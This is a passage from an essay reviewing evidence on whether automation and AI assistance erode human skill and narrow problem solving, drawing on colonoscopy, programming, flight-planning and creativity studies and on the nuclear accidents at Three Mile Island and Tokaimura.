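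The study covered 1,443 patients at four Polish centres who had colonoscopies without AI in the three months before or after the centres introduced it. The adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Differences in the patients' age and sex do not explain the decline. After adjustment for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after the doctors had been exposed to AI, according to figures from the study republished by HMP Global Learning Network, a medical education publisher. The unadjusted detection rates imply a reduction in the odds of about 27 percent.

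A comment published with the study called it "the first real-world clinical evidence for the phenomenon of deskilling" (quoted in Healthcare in Europe, 2025). That is too strong for a comparison of two periods, because the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure, or the doctors may have been busier in the second period. The study did not include comparable centres that had not introduced AI, which could have shown whether detection fell there too.

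Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Three months is a short time for a well-practised visual skill to fade, especially as the doctors were still doing some colonoscopies without AI. They may have become used to the system drawing their attention to growths and searched less carefully when it was off. Budzyń and colleagues concluded that AI might have a negative effect on doctors' behaviour, which could mean either lost skill or less careful searching. If reminding the doctors to search as they did before AI immediately restored their detection rate, that would show they still had the skill.

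Published replies to the study include *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), and one by Levartovsky and Kopylov. Levartovsky and Kopylov cited research on automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, instead of looking for evidence oneself.

Other research suggests the opposite. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* called a study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal about AI-assisted colonoscopy. Doctors could plausibly learn from a system that keeps showing them growths they would have missed. The effect may therefore depend on how they use the system, and the Polish result should not be treated as typical until other centres have repeated the comparison with a control group.

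Finding adenomas takes considerable skill, but it is routine work. The study did not examine how doctors dealt with a growth or complication they had never seen before.

### Programmers learning a new library

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire skills that their older colleagues risk losing. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly assigned half to work with an AI assistant and half without one. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

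The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper also gives a difference of 17 percent, but the gap it reports, 4.15 points out of 27, is about 15 percent. The difference is statistically significant but imprecise, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 4 to 27 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes faster on average, but that could easily be due to chance.

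The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Participants without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, and Shen and Tamkin thought this was probably how they had learned to find errors. Inexperience does not explain the result, because more than half of the participants had been programming for at least seven years, and those without AI scored higher on average at every level of experience.

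Screen recordings showed that people used the assistant very differently. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns:

| Way of using AI | People | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% |
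| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33 percent, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as the group without AI. This suggests that people can use AI and still learn, but the participants chose their own way of using it. In *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a review of such studies, Fan (2026) points out that stronger or more motivated learners may be more likely to ask for explanations. These learners might have done well with any method.

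In an experiment that Fan describes, Bastani and colleagues avoided part of this problem by assigning about 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students to different kinds of assistance. Students who practised with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot later scored 17 percent lower on an exam without AI than those who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints instead of solutions produced no detectable loss. In a trial by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised later scores without AI, and most of the gain remained a week later. So AI does not always prevent learning, and the kind of help it gives seems to matter.

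Shen and Tamkin gave their quiz immediately after the tasks, so they could not tell whether the difference would last. They studied a chat assistant and expected the loss to be greater with coding agents, which can write and revise whole programs with less involvement from the user. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) concludes that such agents improve productivity but harm understanding.

The quiz tested concepts that participants had just used. Finding errors in code helps with unfamiliar problems, but nobody in the experiment had to solve a problem that the library's documentation did not cover. Like the other studies, Shen and Tamkin's therefore measured routine skill, but it measured whether people had learned the skill rather than whether they had kept it.

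### From routine skills to unfamiliar problems

Programmers give mixed accounts of whether AI makes them less inventive. Drawing on interviews with developers, *The Evolution of Information Seeking in Software Development* (2024) identifies a decline in creative problem solving as a notable drawback of AI. Some developers said they pasted errors into ChatGPT instead of working out the cause. Others found that it promoted creativity by showing them new approaches.

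In a later survey, *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), developers reported that when they used AI, they read less documentation, stepped through code less often, and more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do. They reported practically no change in how often they solved hard problems independently, but self-reports can't show whether their ability is intact or has declined without their noticing yet.

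Researchers could test this by training two groups on the chemical plant's cooling system until they performed equally well. For the next six months, one group would control the system by hand and the other would supervise a computer. Both would then face the clogged strainer and failed standby pump in a simulator, with a fire hose available but no procedure that mentioned it. The researchers would first show everyone the current readings and let them practise the controls, so that lapses of attention and clumsy handling could not explain the result. If the supervisors found a workable solution less often, they would probably have lost knowledge needed to invent one.

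The result could go either way. Supervisors who had watched the computer handle many disturbances might know more about the system than people who had been busy operating a valve. None of the studies of pilots, students, endoscopists or programmers rules this out.

### When a lost skill is no longer needed

Some skills are not worth keeping. Few drivers today could start a car with a hand crank, and this does no harm because cars no longer need one. Shen and Tamkin left code-writing questions out of their quiz because they did not want to penalise syntax errors, which a programmer can easily correct with a web search or an AI query.

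Whether an operator can safely lose a skill depends partly on what happens when the machine is unavailable. If there is always a spare tablet in the cockpit, pilots can forget how to use an E6-B slide rule. But a spare doesn't help if someone enters the same wrong distance into both tablets. A pilot who can estimate the fuel needed may notice the mistake, so estimation is useful even if the tablets never fail. If pilots learn to estimate by doing the calculations by hand, an airline that drops hand calculation will have to teach estimation another way.

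For routine work, the machine's benefit may outweigh the loss of skill. Suppose AI did reduce unaided detection in colonoscopy from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, and that doctors using it found adenomas in 32.4 percent of colonoscopies, a figure invented for this example. Overall detection would then be higher than before if AI was available for more than 60 percent of colonoscopies. But this average could hide a serious loss if the AI consistently missed an unusual kind of growth, because patients with that growth would still depend on the doctor's own search.

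It is harder to judge which skills an unforeseen situation will require. Before United 232, few people would have considered steering with the engines an essential skill for airline pilots. The crew could improvise because they understood how thrust affects an aircraft. An organisation can't keep its operators practised in every old method, but letting them lose their understanding of how the process works is riskier than letting them forget how to use a particular tool.

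## Do a machine's suggestions narrow the solutions people consider?

An operator who understands her process may still think of fewer solutions if a computer proposes one first. When the flow of cooling water drops in the chemical plant, a screen that recommends the standby pump gives her something to do at once. But she may then think only about whether to start the pump, rather than how to cool the vessel, and overlook the fire hose. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a study of decision tools for pilots, describes this as reasoning backward from a recommendation instead of forward from the situation.

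### Thirty pilots and four storms

Airline crews often have to change route in flight, usually because of weather. There may be hundreds of possible routes around a storm, and the best one depends on wind, fuel, turbulence and how much the crew trusts the forecast. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) used this task to test how a computer's suggestions affect the plans people make.

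They recruited 30 airline pilots with an average of 9,300 hours of commercial flying and randomly gave each of them one of three versions of a planning program:

- Ten pilots could only sketch. They clicked on navigation points to draw a route, and the computer filled in the altitudes, fuel use and arrival time.
- Ten could also request a route. They set the worst turbulence and rain they would accept, and the computer found the shortest route within those limits.
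- Ten had both of these tools and also received a route automatically at the start of each case. This route avoided all the turbulence and rain in the forecast.

All three groups had the same weather maps, which showed current conditions and a forecast for one hour ahead. The pilots thought aloud while they worked on the same four cases in the same order.

In the first case, a line of thunderstorms blocked the way from Portland to Northbrook, near Chicago. All 30 pilots went around the northern end. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it proposed, which turned south soon after passing the storm. Of the 10 pilots who sketched their routes, only 2 chose that one, while 6 stayed farther north in case the storm moved.

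The pilots' comments suggest why. A pilot sketching a northern route had to choose the next leg at a point close to the storm. He zoomed in on the map, saw how near one leg came to the bad weather, and wondered what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots saw a finished line on a map of the whole country and had no reason to look closely at that turn, so they checked the fuel and time and found the route acceptable.

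Both routes were reasonable, so the computer did no harm here. Layton and colleagues admitted that they had not foreseen the difference. They had predicted in general terms that people who received suggestions would think less about uncertain forecasts, but did not notice that their first case would test this.

### When the suggestion helped

In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, pilots could pass a storm on either side. The southern part of the storm looked smaller, but the winds favoured the northern route. Four of the 10 sketching pilots went south, which took about 8 minutes longer and used about 3 percent more fuel. Nineteen of the 20 pilots with access to computer routes went north. The difference between the three groups was statistically significant.

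The sketching pilots considered at least as many options as the others. Eight of them drew routes in both directions, compared with five of those who could request a route and four of those who received one automatically. At least two of the four sketching pilots who went south had therefore also drawn a northern route, and the program displayed the fuel and arrival time for every route they drew. Three of the sketching pilots never opened the wind map, so they did not realise they would face strong headwinds in the south.

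A wider search is useful only if the person can tell which of the results is best. The computer always included the wind in its calculations, so a pilot who accepted its route benefited without having to think about wind.

### When the suggestion misled

Layton and colleagues designed the third case so that the computer would give bad advice. Thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some reaching 43,000 feet, while the aircraft could climb only to 33,000. The automatic route went east, between two severe storms that might merge. The computer proposed this route because it treated the forecast as certain, an example of the brittleness described earlier. If a pilot asked for a route that allowed light turbulence and rain, the computer proposed a more sensible one to the west.

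This situation was new to the machine, but the pilots knew that forecasts of summer storms are often wrong, so they should have been well placed to correct the machine.

| Third case | Sketching only | Route on request | Automatic route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the poor eastern route | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Drew up routes in more than one direction | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

An earlier report on the experiment, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, stated that one design caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. The ratio is correct, but it compares four pilots with one, and that difference is not statistically significant. If the tools had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 30 percent of the time. The researchers would have needed about 32 pilots in each group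 to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 10 and 40 percent.

The order of the cases also makes the result harder to interpret. Pilots who used the computer's routes had received two good ones before the third storm, so they may have trusted the bad one more than they would have at the start. Trust also builds up this way in real work, so the order is realistic, but the experiment can't show how much of the effect depends on the order.

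The second row of the table shows that nine of the ten pilots who received a route automatically also drew up an alternative in another direction, so they did not accept the suggestion blindly. The number somewhat overstates how much they explored, since they started with one route already on the screen and may have needed only one more to count as having explored two directions. Still, most of them did the extra work, and four chose the poor route anyway.

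### How a rejected alternative leads back to the first suggestion

Layton and colleagues explained this result by following what individual pilots did. One pilot in the automatic group first compared the eastern route with his original plan, before looking at any weather. He then sketched a route to the west. The display showed a forecast of moderate turbulence at some altitudes during the last third of that route, so he rejected it and chose the computer's route. When the researchers asked him afterwards, he said he would prefer the western route.

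Several pilots took the same two steps. First, they rejected the western route because it failed on one criterion, turbulence, without weighing this against its advantages. The psychologist Amos Tversky called this strategy elimination by aspects. It saves effort when there are many options, but it can eliminate the best one for a minor fault. Second, having rejected their own alternative, they fell back on the route they had received at the start. They did not seem to consider what would happen to that route if the storms moved, although this was its main weakness.

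The computer's settings may have contributed to the first step. Its automatic route had to avoid all forecast turbulence, so any pilot who judged the alternatives by turbulence was using the same standard as the computer. The eastern route would look good by that standard no matter how dangerous the storms beside it were. Layton and colleagues did not test this possibility.

People can make a similar mistake without a suggestion. The one sketching pilot who chose the eastern route decided at each navigation point where to go next. Each choice seemed to take him away from the nearest storm, but together they led him between the two severe storms, and he never compared the whole route with one to the west. He also said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Another sketching pilot avoided the danger by flying all the way around the eastern side of the weather, which used 24 percent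 more fuel than the reasonable western route.

Pilots did not always accept a poor suggestion. One pilot who requested a route received the eastern one, examined the weather and sketched two western routes of his own. He chose the first and planned to change it if the storms developed differently.

The groups did not clearly differ in the fourth case, a single storm near Dallas. A northern route was slightly shorter, while a southern one was safer if the storm kept moving northeast. Seven of the 10 pilots who automatically received the northern route took it, compared with 5 in each of the other groups. The suggestion may have had less influence because there were only a few sensible ways around this storm. The choice also depended on preference, as some pilots thought staying away from the storm was worth an extra 3 minutes.

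Across the four cases, the suggestions did not consistently reduce the number of directions pilots considered. The sketching pilots were the most likely to compare different directions in the first two cases, and the pilots with automatic routes were the most likely to do so in the last two. There is stronger evidence that suggestions changed which details pilots examined and which plan they returned to when they ran into difficulty.

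The benefits and harms are hard to compare because they occur in different cases. If 1 in 1,000 storms resembled the third case, the rest resembled the second, and the results from these small samples were accurate, automatic routes would save an average of about 1.2 percent of fuel in the ordinary storms. They would also lead to about 300 more poor choices in every million storms. An airline would notice the fuel savings within months, but it might take years to connect a few dangerous flights with the planning tool.

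### Other planners

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, added 27 dispatchers, who plan airline flights from the ground, to the 30 pilots. They concluded that a suggestion can have a significant effect if it arrives early in a person's evaluation of the problem. It may influence both how she assesses the situation and how she compares solutions. This would make the effect harder to correct, because someone who has misjudged the weather will also misjudge any alternatives she thinks of later.

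A follow-up in military planning found a weaker effect. In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder tested a program that lists ways an enemy might position its forces. Eighteen members of the American armed forces each worked on three scenarios. In one scenario, the program's list left out every arrangement in which the enemy guarded all the approaches.

Two evaluators scored the participants' lists for quality. The program improved scores overall, mainly by helping people with less experience. On the flawed scenario, the average score did not fall significantly, but five people apparently repeated the program's omission when using it, while only one left out the same thing when working by hand. Three of the five were experts, out of only five experts in the study. The numbers are tiny, and the paper is inconsistent about how many people repeated the mistake, but the results give no reason to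 assume that experience protects against a bad suggestion.

According to Hayes and colleagues, the flight-planning researchers found that people were less likely to adopt a flawed solution if they explored the problem before seeing the solution. The military study did not find this. Four of the five people who repeated the omission had made their own lists first. But two of the study's three procedures asked people to begin on their own, so about 12 of the 18 people probably did so on the flawed scenario. The omission was therefore repeated by roughly four of the 12 who began on their own and one of the six who did not, and these groups are too small to show whether the order matters.

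Hayes and colleagues suspected that the type of flaw mattered. Their program gave an incomplete list that a person could add to, while the flight planner gave a single route that looked complete but was risky. The distinction seems useful for the chemical plant too. If a screen lists three possible responses to low flow, the operator can still think of a fourth, but may assume that the list is complete.

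### Automation bias

Automation bias, in which people rely on a machine's advice or the absence of an alert instead of searching for evidence themselves, does not cover all of this. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who introduced the term in the 1990s, distinguished errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not report it, from errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice although other available information contradicts it.

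In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students performed a simulated flight task with or without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. The computer was highly reliable but sometimes failed to report an event. Students without the computer noticed 97 percent of these events, while those with it noticed 59 percent. Some also followed the computer's wrong recommendations, even when these contradicted instruments they knew to be completely reliable.

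If the operator in the chemical plant does not look at the flow meter because no alarm has sounded, she is showing automation bias. The problem is different if she looks at the meter, checks the pump and considers another source of water, but then returns to the computer's first proposal because her own idea had a flaw. In that case she has searched for evidence but still favored the first suggestion without good reason.

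The third flight-planning case looks more like the second of these. All 30 pilots opened the radar map. Of the pilots who received a route automatically, 8 looked at weather fronts, 5 at winds and 9 at the network of permitted routes, compared with 10, 5 and 10 of those who sketched. The two groups looked at much the same information. In the first case, only 5 of the 10 pilots with automatic routes displayed the network, compared with all 10 who sketched, so automation bias may have played a larger part there.

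Layton and colleagues considered labels such as "overreliance" too shallow to guide designers because they do not explain how a particular display leads to a particular mistake. The criticism is fair. A reminder to check the radar would help an operator who had not looked at it, but the pilots who chose the eastern route had looked. They needed a reason to examine the computer's route as critically as their own.

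An overall acceptance rate can't separate these effects either. When Alaska Airlines tried out a route-planning program for six months in 2020, its dispatchers accepted 32 percent of the suggestions, according to the magazine Aerospace America. The figure does not show whether the rejected suggestions were bad, or whether a suggestion influenced the route a dispatcher drew instead.

A first suggestion can narrow the solutions people consider even when it doesn't come from a machine. In *Design Fixation* (1991), Jansson and Smith gave engineers design problems, such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them an example. Those who saw an example tended to copy its features, including faults that the instructions had told them to avoid. Automation may make the problem more common because a computer can produce a first suggestion for every situation within seconds and present it as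 a finished plan.

### One person's ideas and a group's

A suggestion can improve each person's ideas and still reduce the variety of ideas in the group. Suppose ten chemical plants run the same cooling program and have the same clogged strainer and failed pump. Each operator, working alone, has a 20 percent chance of thinking of something that works. If they think independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent.

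Now suppose the program suggests a response that has a 50 percent chance of working, and all ten operators adopt it. Each operator's chance of success has more than doubled. But the ten plants succeed or fail together, so the chance that at least one operator finds a solution has dropped from 89 to 50 percent.

The better arrangement depends on whether operators at different plants can share what they learn. If all ten emergencies happen at once and nobody has time to call a colleague, operators using the program save five plants on average instead of two. If the problem develops slowly and one operator can tell the others what worked, independent thinking is better, because the group needs only one good idea. In a single control room with three operators, the two arrangements are about equal, because there is a 49 percent chance that at least one of three people thinking independently will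 succeed.

The example assumes that the operators recognise a good idea when one of them has it, and that people who work without the program think independently. But operators with the same training may all have the same idea, or none. The calculation still shows that an experiment that measures only the average quality of people's ideas can miss a loss that matters to an organisation.

### Experiments with generative AI

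Generative AI, which produces new text or images on request, has made this loss easier to study because it can offer suggestions on almost any subject. Doshi and Hauser (2024) examined both quality and variety in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*. They randomly assigned 293 people to write an eight-sentence story with no help, with access to one story idea from GPT-4, or with access to up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories without knowing which writers had used AI.

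Writers who could get five ideas from AI received ratings about 8 percent higher for novelty and 9 percent higher for usefulness than those without help. Usefulness included whether a publisher could develop the story into a book. The writers who had scored lowest on a separate creativity test gained the most. But the stories written with AI ideas were also more similar to one another.

The same pattern is clearer in brainstorming. In earlier experiments by Lee and Chung, judges rated people's ideas as more creative when they had used ChatGPT. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) reanalysed those ideas in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*. In one task, participants invented a toy that used a brick and a fan. Only 6 percent of the ideas from people with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100 percent in the comparison group. Nine participants who had never met gave their toy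 the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle".

If nine people all propose a toy castle, a company looking for new toys would notice that it has only one idea. A judge who rates one toy at a time will miss the repetition, because the ninth castle is as good as the first. Operators facing an unfamiliar fault are in a similar position if they all consult the same model. Asking more of them for advice may add agreement but no new information, and the agreement could make a wrong idea look well supported.

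*Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar et al., 2025) examines what happens when the AI is unavailable, which neither of the earlier experiments shows. It reports two experiments with 1,100 participants in total. One tested divergent thinking, which means producing many different ideas, such as uses for an everyday object. The other tested convergent thinking, which means finding a single answer, such as a word that links three others. Some participants received direct answers from a language model, some received coach-like guidance, and some had no help. Everyone then worked without assistance.

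The model improved people's performance while they were using it. When they later worked without it, they generally did no better than participants who had worked alone throughout, and there were signs that they did worse. Kumar and colleagues concluded that assistance may hinder later independent creativity. Both stages took place in a single session, so the experiment can't show whether months of use would cause a lasting loss. People may have been following the kind of idea the model had just shown them, in which case the effect could fade within hours.

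Much more capable models have since replaced the ones used in these studies, so the effects may now be larger or smaller. A newer model might offer a wider range of ideas, particularly if the user asks for one. But it could also reduce variety further, because people have more reason to accept a better model's first answer.

### From stories to emergencies

These experiments are only indirect evidence about emergencies, because readers can prefer one story ending to another without either having to solve a physical problem. In an emergency, a reactor vessel will overheat if the operator's idea is wrong, however original it is. The ratings of the stories' novelty and usefulness therefore do not measure creative problem solving in the sense used here.

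The participants also differed from operators in that most were not experts in the task and nobody depended on the result. An operator's detailed knowledge of her plant might help her reject a generic suggestion, but she may have only minutes to think, whereas a writer with time to spare can ask for a second idea. Under time pressure, a suggestion could be both more useful and harder to resist, because it saves her from starting with nothing.

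Variety in operators' responses is valuable when the standard response has failed or does not exist. When a foreseen fault occurs, however, an organisation wants every operator to follow the procedure that engineers have tested, and ten different responses would be a sign of bad training. Designers have difficulty serving both cases because a computer usually offers its suggestion before anyone knows which kind of fault has occurred.

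The flight-planning experiment is closer to an emergency because professionals were doing a version of their own job, with weather that could have endangered an aircraft. But the pilots in the third case did not need to invent a solution, since a good western route existed and many of them found it, though some rejected it. If the good solution had been new, a pilot would have had to think of it and then choose it over a finished plan on the screen. The experiments with stories and toys suggest that thinking of a new solution may become harder when everyone starts from a machine's idea, and the flight-planning experiment suggests that choosing it may become harder too. No study described here tested both steps together in an emergency.

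## Do procedures that make operators reliable stop them from improvising?

An operator may get a ready-made answer from a manual as well as from a computer. When the flow of cooling water drops in the chemical plant, the manual may tell her to open the valve fully, start the standby pump and, if neither helps, stop the run. Engineers can check these steps in advance, and every operator will take them in the same order. But the steps don't include improvised solutions, such as supplying the cooling water with a fire hose.

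Bainbridge wrote that procedures cannot cover every possibility, so organisations expect operators to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely on them for intelligence. Organisations make work reliable by reducing differences in what people do, but an operator who improvises has to do something different. Two nuclear accidents illustrate how following procedures and improvising can each go wrong.

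### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at Three Mile Island opened to release excess pressure, as designed, but then failed to close. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, a control room light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed, and the reactor lost cooling water for more than two hours.

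An emergency system automatically began pumping in 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The operators cut the flow to less than 100. They had learned to keep the water in the pressurizer at a specified level, and feared the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water, which would leave no steam to absorb changes in pressure.

A rising level in the pressurizer normally means that the reactor has more water. But this leak was at the top of the pressurizer. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, so the level rose even though the total amount of water was falling. The commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, despite the stuck valve, if the operators had not cut the injection.

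The written procedures were little help. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that water would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve, called the block valve. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the printer that recorded them fell over an hour and a half behind.

Operators at Davis-Besse, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had made the same mistake in September 1977. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and they interfered with the injection. The reactor was running at only 9 percent power, and they shut the block valve after about 20 minutes, so there were no serious consequences. An engineer at the manufacturer later warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. An official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the American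 regulator, also pointed out the risk of operator error. Neither organisation told other plants what operators should do.

Some people in the industry therefore already knew of the situation, although it was new to the crew at Three Mile Island. Two crews made the same mistake, which suggests that the trained rule was more at fault than any individual's carelessness. The Three Mile Island crew hardly needed to be inventive, since closing the block valve or leaving the injection alone would have prevented the damage. But they had to recognise that the rule no longer applied, and their training had not taught them when to stop using it.

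### Tokaimura

Twenty years later, three workers at a uranium-processing plant in Tokaimura, Japan, were preparing a solution for reactor fuel. When enough enriched uranium collects in one place, it reaches criticality, the state in which neutrons from splitting atoms split enough other atoms to sustain a chain reaction. Engineers can prevent this by limiting the amount of uranium or by using tall, narrow vessels, from which many neutrons escape before they hit another atom.

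The plant's licence used both methods. It limited uranium at this level of enrichment to 2.4 kilograms and restricted the shape of a vessel called the buffer column, according to the IAEA's *Report on the Preliminary Fact Finding Mission Following the Accident* (1999). In the approved process, workers dissolved uranium powder in one tank and passed the solution through the buffer column on its way to a precipitation tank. On 30 September 1999, the workers bypassed the first tank and the column. They poured a solution containing several times the permitted amount of uranium straight into the precipitation tank, which was wide enough for a chain reaction to start.

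All three workers developed acute radiation syndrome, and two later died. The authorities evacuated about 161 people and advised some 310,000 to stay indoors for about 18 hours. The company had no procedure for a criticality accident because planners had considered such an accident unrealistic.

EHS Today's *Human Error Causes Japan Nuclear Accident* (1999) reported that the IAEA attributed the accident to human error and serious breaches of safety principles. This puts too much emphasis on the three workers. Japanese investigators found that the company had already changed its manual, without the regulator's approval, to let workers dissolve the powder in steel buckets. The workers then took a further shortcut that even the changed manual did not allow. They had received little training about criticality and could not have seen the danger by looking at the liquid.

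Outsiders had little chance to notice, because the building was in use for a total of only about two months a year and Japanese law apparently did not require periodic inspections of such plants during operation. After reviewing the official reports, NRC staff judged that their own oversight made a similar accident unlikely at American fuel plants. Inspectors can detect a shortcut that workers use repeatedly, but they are much less useful to an operator who has ten minutes to decide whether a rule fits.

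Tokaimura is strong evidence against letting workers alter a method when they don't know what it protects against. It is weaker evidence against improvising in novel situations, because nothing unforeseen had happened that morning. The approved method would have worked, and the workers departed from it to save time.

### The case for tight standardisation

The American engineer Frederick Taylor gave the classic argument for standard methods in 1911. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) summarises his approach in four steps. Managers analyse a task to find the most efficient way of doing it, select people who suit the work, train them to do what it requires and no more, and use pay to make sure they comply.

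Taylor was mainly interested in efficiency, but there are also good safety reasons for standard methods. A procedure can contain knowledge from accidents and calculations that the person following it has never seen. It also lets colleagues predict what that person will do. If one worker at Tokaimura had put an extra batch into the tank without telling anyone, the next worker could not have kept to the mass limit even if he had tried.

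These benefits depend on the procedure being right for the situation. An operator trained only in the required steps may not know enough to tell when the procedure is wrong. Engineers can improve it after each accident, as a defender of tight standardisation might recommend, but that only helps with situations that have already occurred, and at Three Mile Island the industry failed to make even those improvements.

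### Weick and shared premises

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies need to be managed in two incompatible ways. Their parts can interact in unexpected ways, so the people closest to a problem need freedom to investigate and respond. But disturbances also spread quickly, so central managers need everyone to follow a prearranged response. Perrow thought that an organisation could not do both at once, and that serious accidents in systems such as nuclear plants were therefore inevitable.

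Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control centres and power stations that did dangerous work with few serious accidents, and called them high-reliability organisations. The psychologist Karl Weick, who developed these ideas, argued in 1987 that an organisation can centralise first and decentralise afterwards, by teaching everyone the same premises, such as which goals come first and which signs mean danger, and then letting them make their own decisions. Those decisions should fit together because they start from the same assumptions. On an aircraft carrier, for example, even the most junior person on the flight deck may stop flight operations if they see a hazard.

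The carrier example shows that strict discipline and local authority can coexist. But it is easier to let people stop work than to let them invent a new way of doing it, because stopping usually leaves the system in a safe state. Pilots of an aircraft in flight and operators of a reactor that is still producing heat cannot simply stop.

Shared premises can also be wrong. The operators at both Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse believed that a full pressurizer meant too much water, so leaving the decision to the crew did not protect either plant. An organisation that follows Weick's advice also needs people who question its premises, and it has to act on what they find.

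Weick's own study of the 1949 Mann Gulch fire in Montana shows why some shared understanding is still necessary. As a grass fire gained on a crew of firefighters, their foreman, Wagner Dodge, lit a second fire, intending to lie down in the burned area, where the main fire would have no fuel. Nobody had taught him this technique. He called to the others to join him, but they didn't understand what he was doing and ran on. Dodge survived, but 13 men died. His solution met the definition of creative problem solving, but it could save the crew only if they trusted him enough to join him.

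### Hollnagel and everyday adjustment

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, objects to treating variation mainly as a source of error. He argues that working conditions never quite match the plan, so people constantly adjust what they do, and that this is why things usually go right. NASA's researchers recorded everyday adaptations among pilots and controllers, which supports the first part of his claim, that people adjust to conditions the plan didn't match. Hollnagel adds that failures come from the same kinds of adjustment as successes.

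Hollnagel and Dekker extend the argument to training, procedures, design and automation, the usual remedies for unreliable work. They use "irony" in Bainbridge's sense, to mean a solution that makes a problem bigger. Designers base each remedy on work as they imagine it, which always differs from work as people do it. The remedy then creates new gaps, which operators have to fill by varying what they do.

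One of their examples is a 1996 study of operating rooms by Cook and Woods. A hospital had introduced a computer system for monitoring patients during heart surgery, but rapid changes in blood pressure were hard to follow on its standard display. Before each operation, technicians plugged in the sensors in a particular way, labeled the channels, reset the sensors to zero and opened a special window. Staff came to call the result the "normal" screen, although they had to recreate it every time. A procedure that banned this preparation would have made the work more uniform but put patients at greater risk.

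Hollnagel and Dekker also explain how a machine can prevent improvisation even when the rules allow it. They describe a machine as a finite automaton, which has a fixed set of states and inputs. A function λ determines what happens next:

next state = λ(present state, input)

If the designers did not define λ for an input, the machine may ignore it or go to a default state. If they defined it carelessly, the machine may misread the input and malfunction. The person must therefore choose from a list the designers made in advance, like a caller working through a telephone menu. In the chemical plant, the operator can use the fire hose partly because it isn't connected to the computer. If she wanted to flush the strainer by running the standby pump backward, she couldn't do it from the control room unless the computer had a command for reversing the pump.

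Hollnagel and Dekker write that breaking procedures can be safer than following them, especially in unusual situations. They cite an account of the 1988 fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform. Many workers waited in the accommodation block for a helicopter rescue, as they had learned to do in emergency training, and died there. Many of the survivors had left on their own initiative and climbed down or jumped into the sea.

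The paper makes a good case that organisations cannot eliminate variation and would be unwise to try. But its argument is conceptual, with no new data, and it does not establish that the remedies do more harm than good overall. Aviation would not obviously be safer without checklists. Hollnagel and Dekker themselves want to keep variation "within acceptable limits", but without using constraints and compliance. At Tokaimura the limit was a quantity of uranium, and it is hard to see how a plant could stay within it without a constraint.

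Their more practical suggestion is to ask workers what gets in their way, including which of the organisation's demands they consider the stupidest. If a specialist had asked the Tokaimura workers this and heard about the buckets, the company might have discovered the danger in time. It could also have installed a narrow precipitation tank, in which a chain reaction would have been far less likely whatever the workers did. A physical safeguard like this can leave people freer to vary the rest of their work.

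### Firefighters who improvise within a structure

*The Incident Command System* (2001), by Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts, describes a more deliberate combination of procedure and improvisation in how a fire department organised its response to emergencies. The system looks bureaucratic, with standard roles, a clear chain of command and a common vocabulary. The first officer on the scene takes command and fills other roles only as the emergency requires them. People who arrive later can join quickly because they already know what each role involves.

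The structure can change during the emergency. People switch roles, and a decision may pass to someone with relevant expertise while the formal ranks stay the same. If an attack on a fire is failing, the commander can withdraw everyone and start again with a different plan. Bigley and Roberts found that the department also let firefighters improvise, within limits, with tools, rules and routines.

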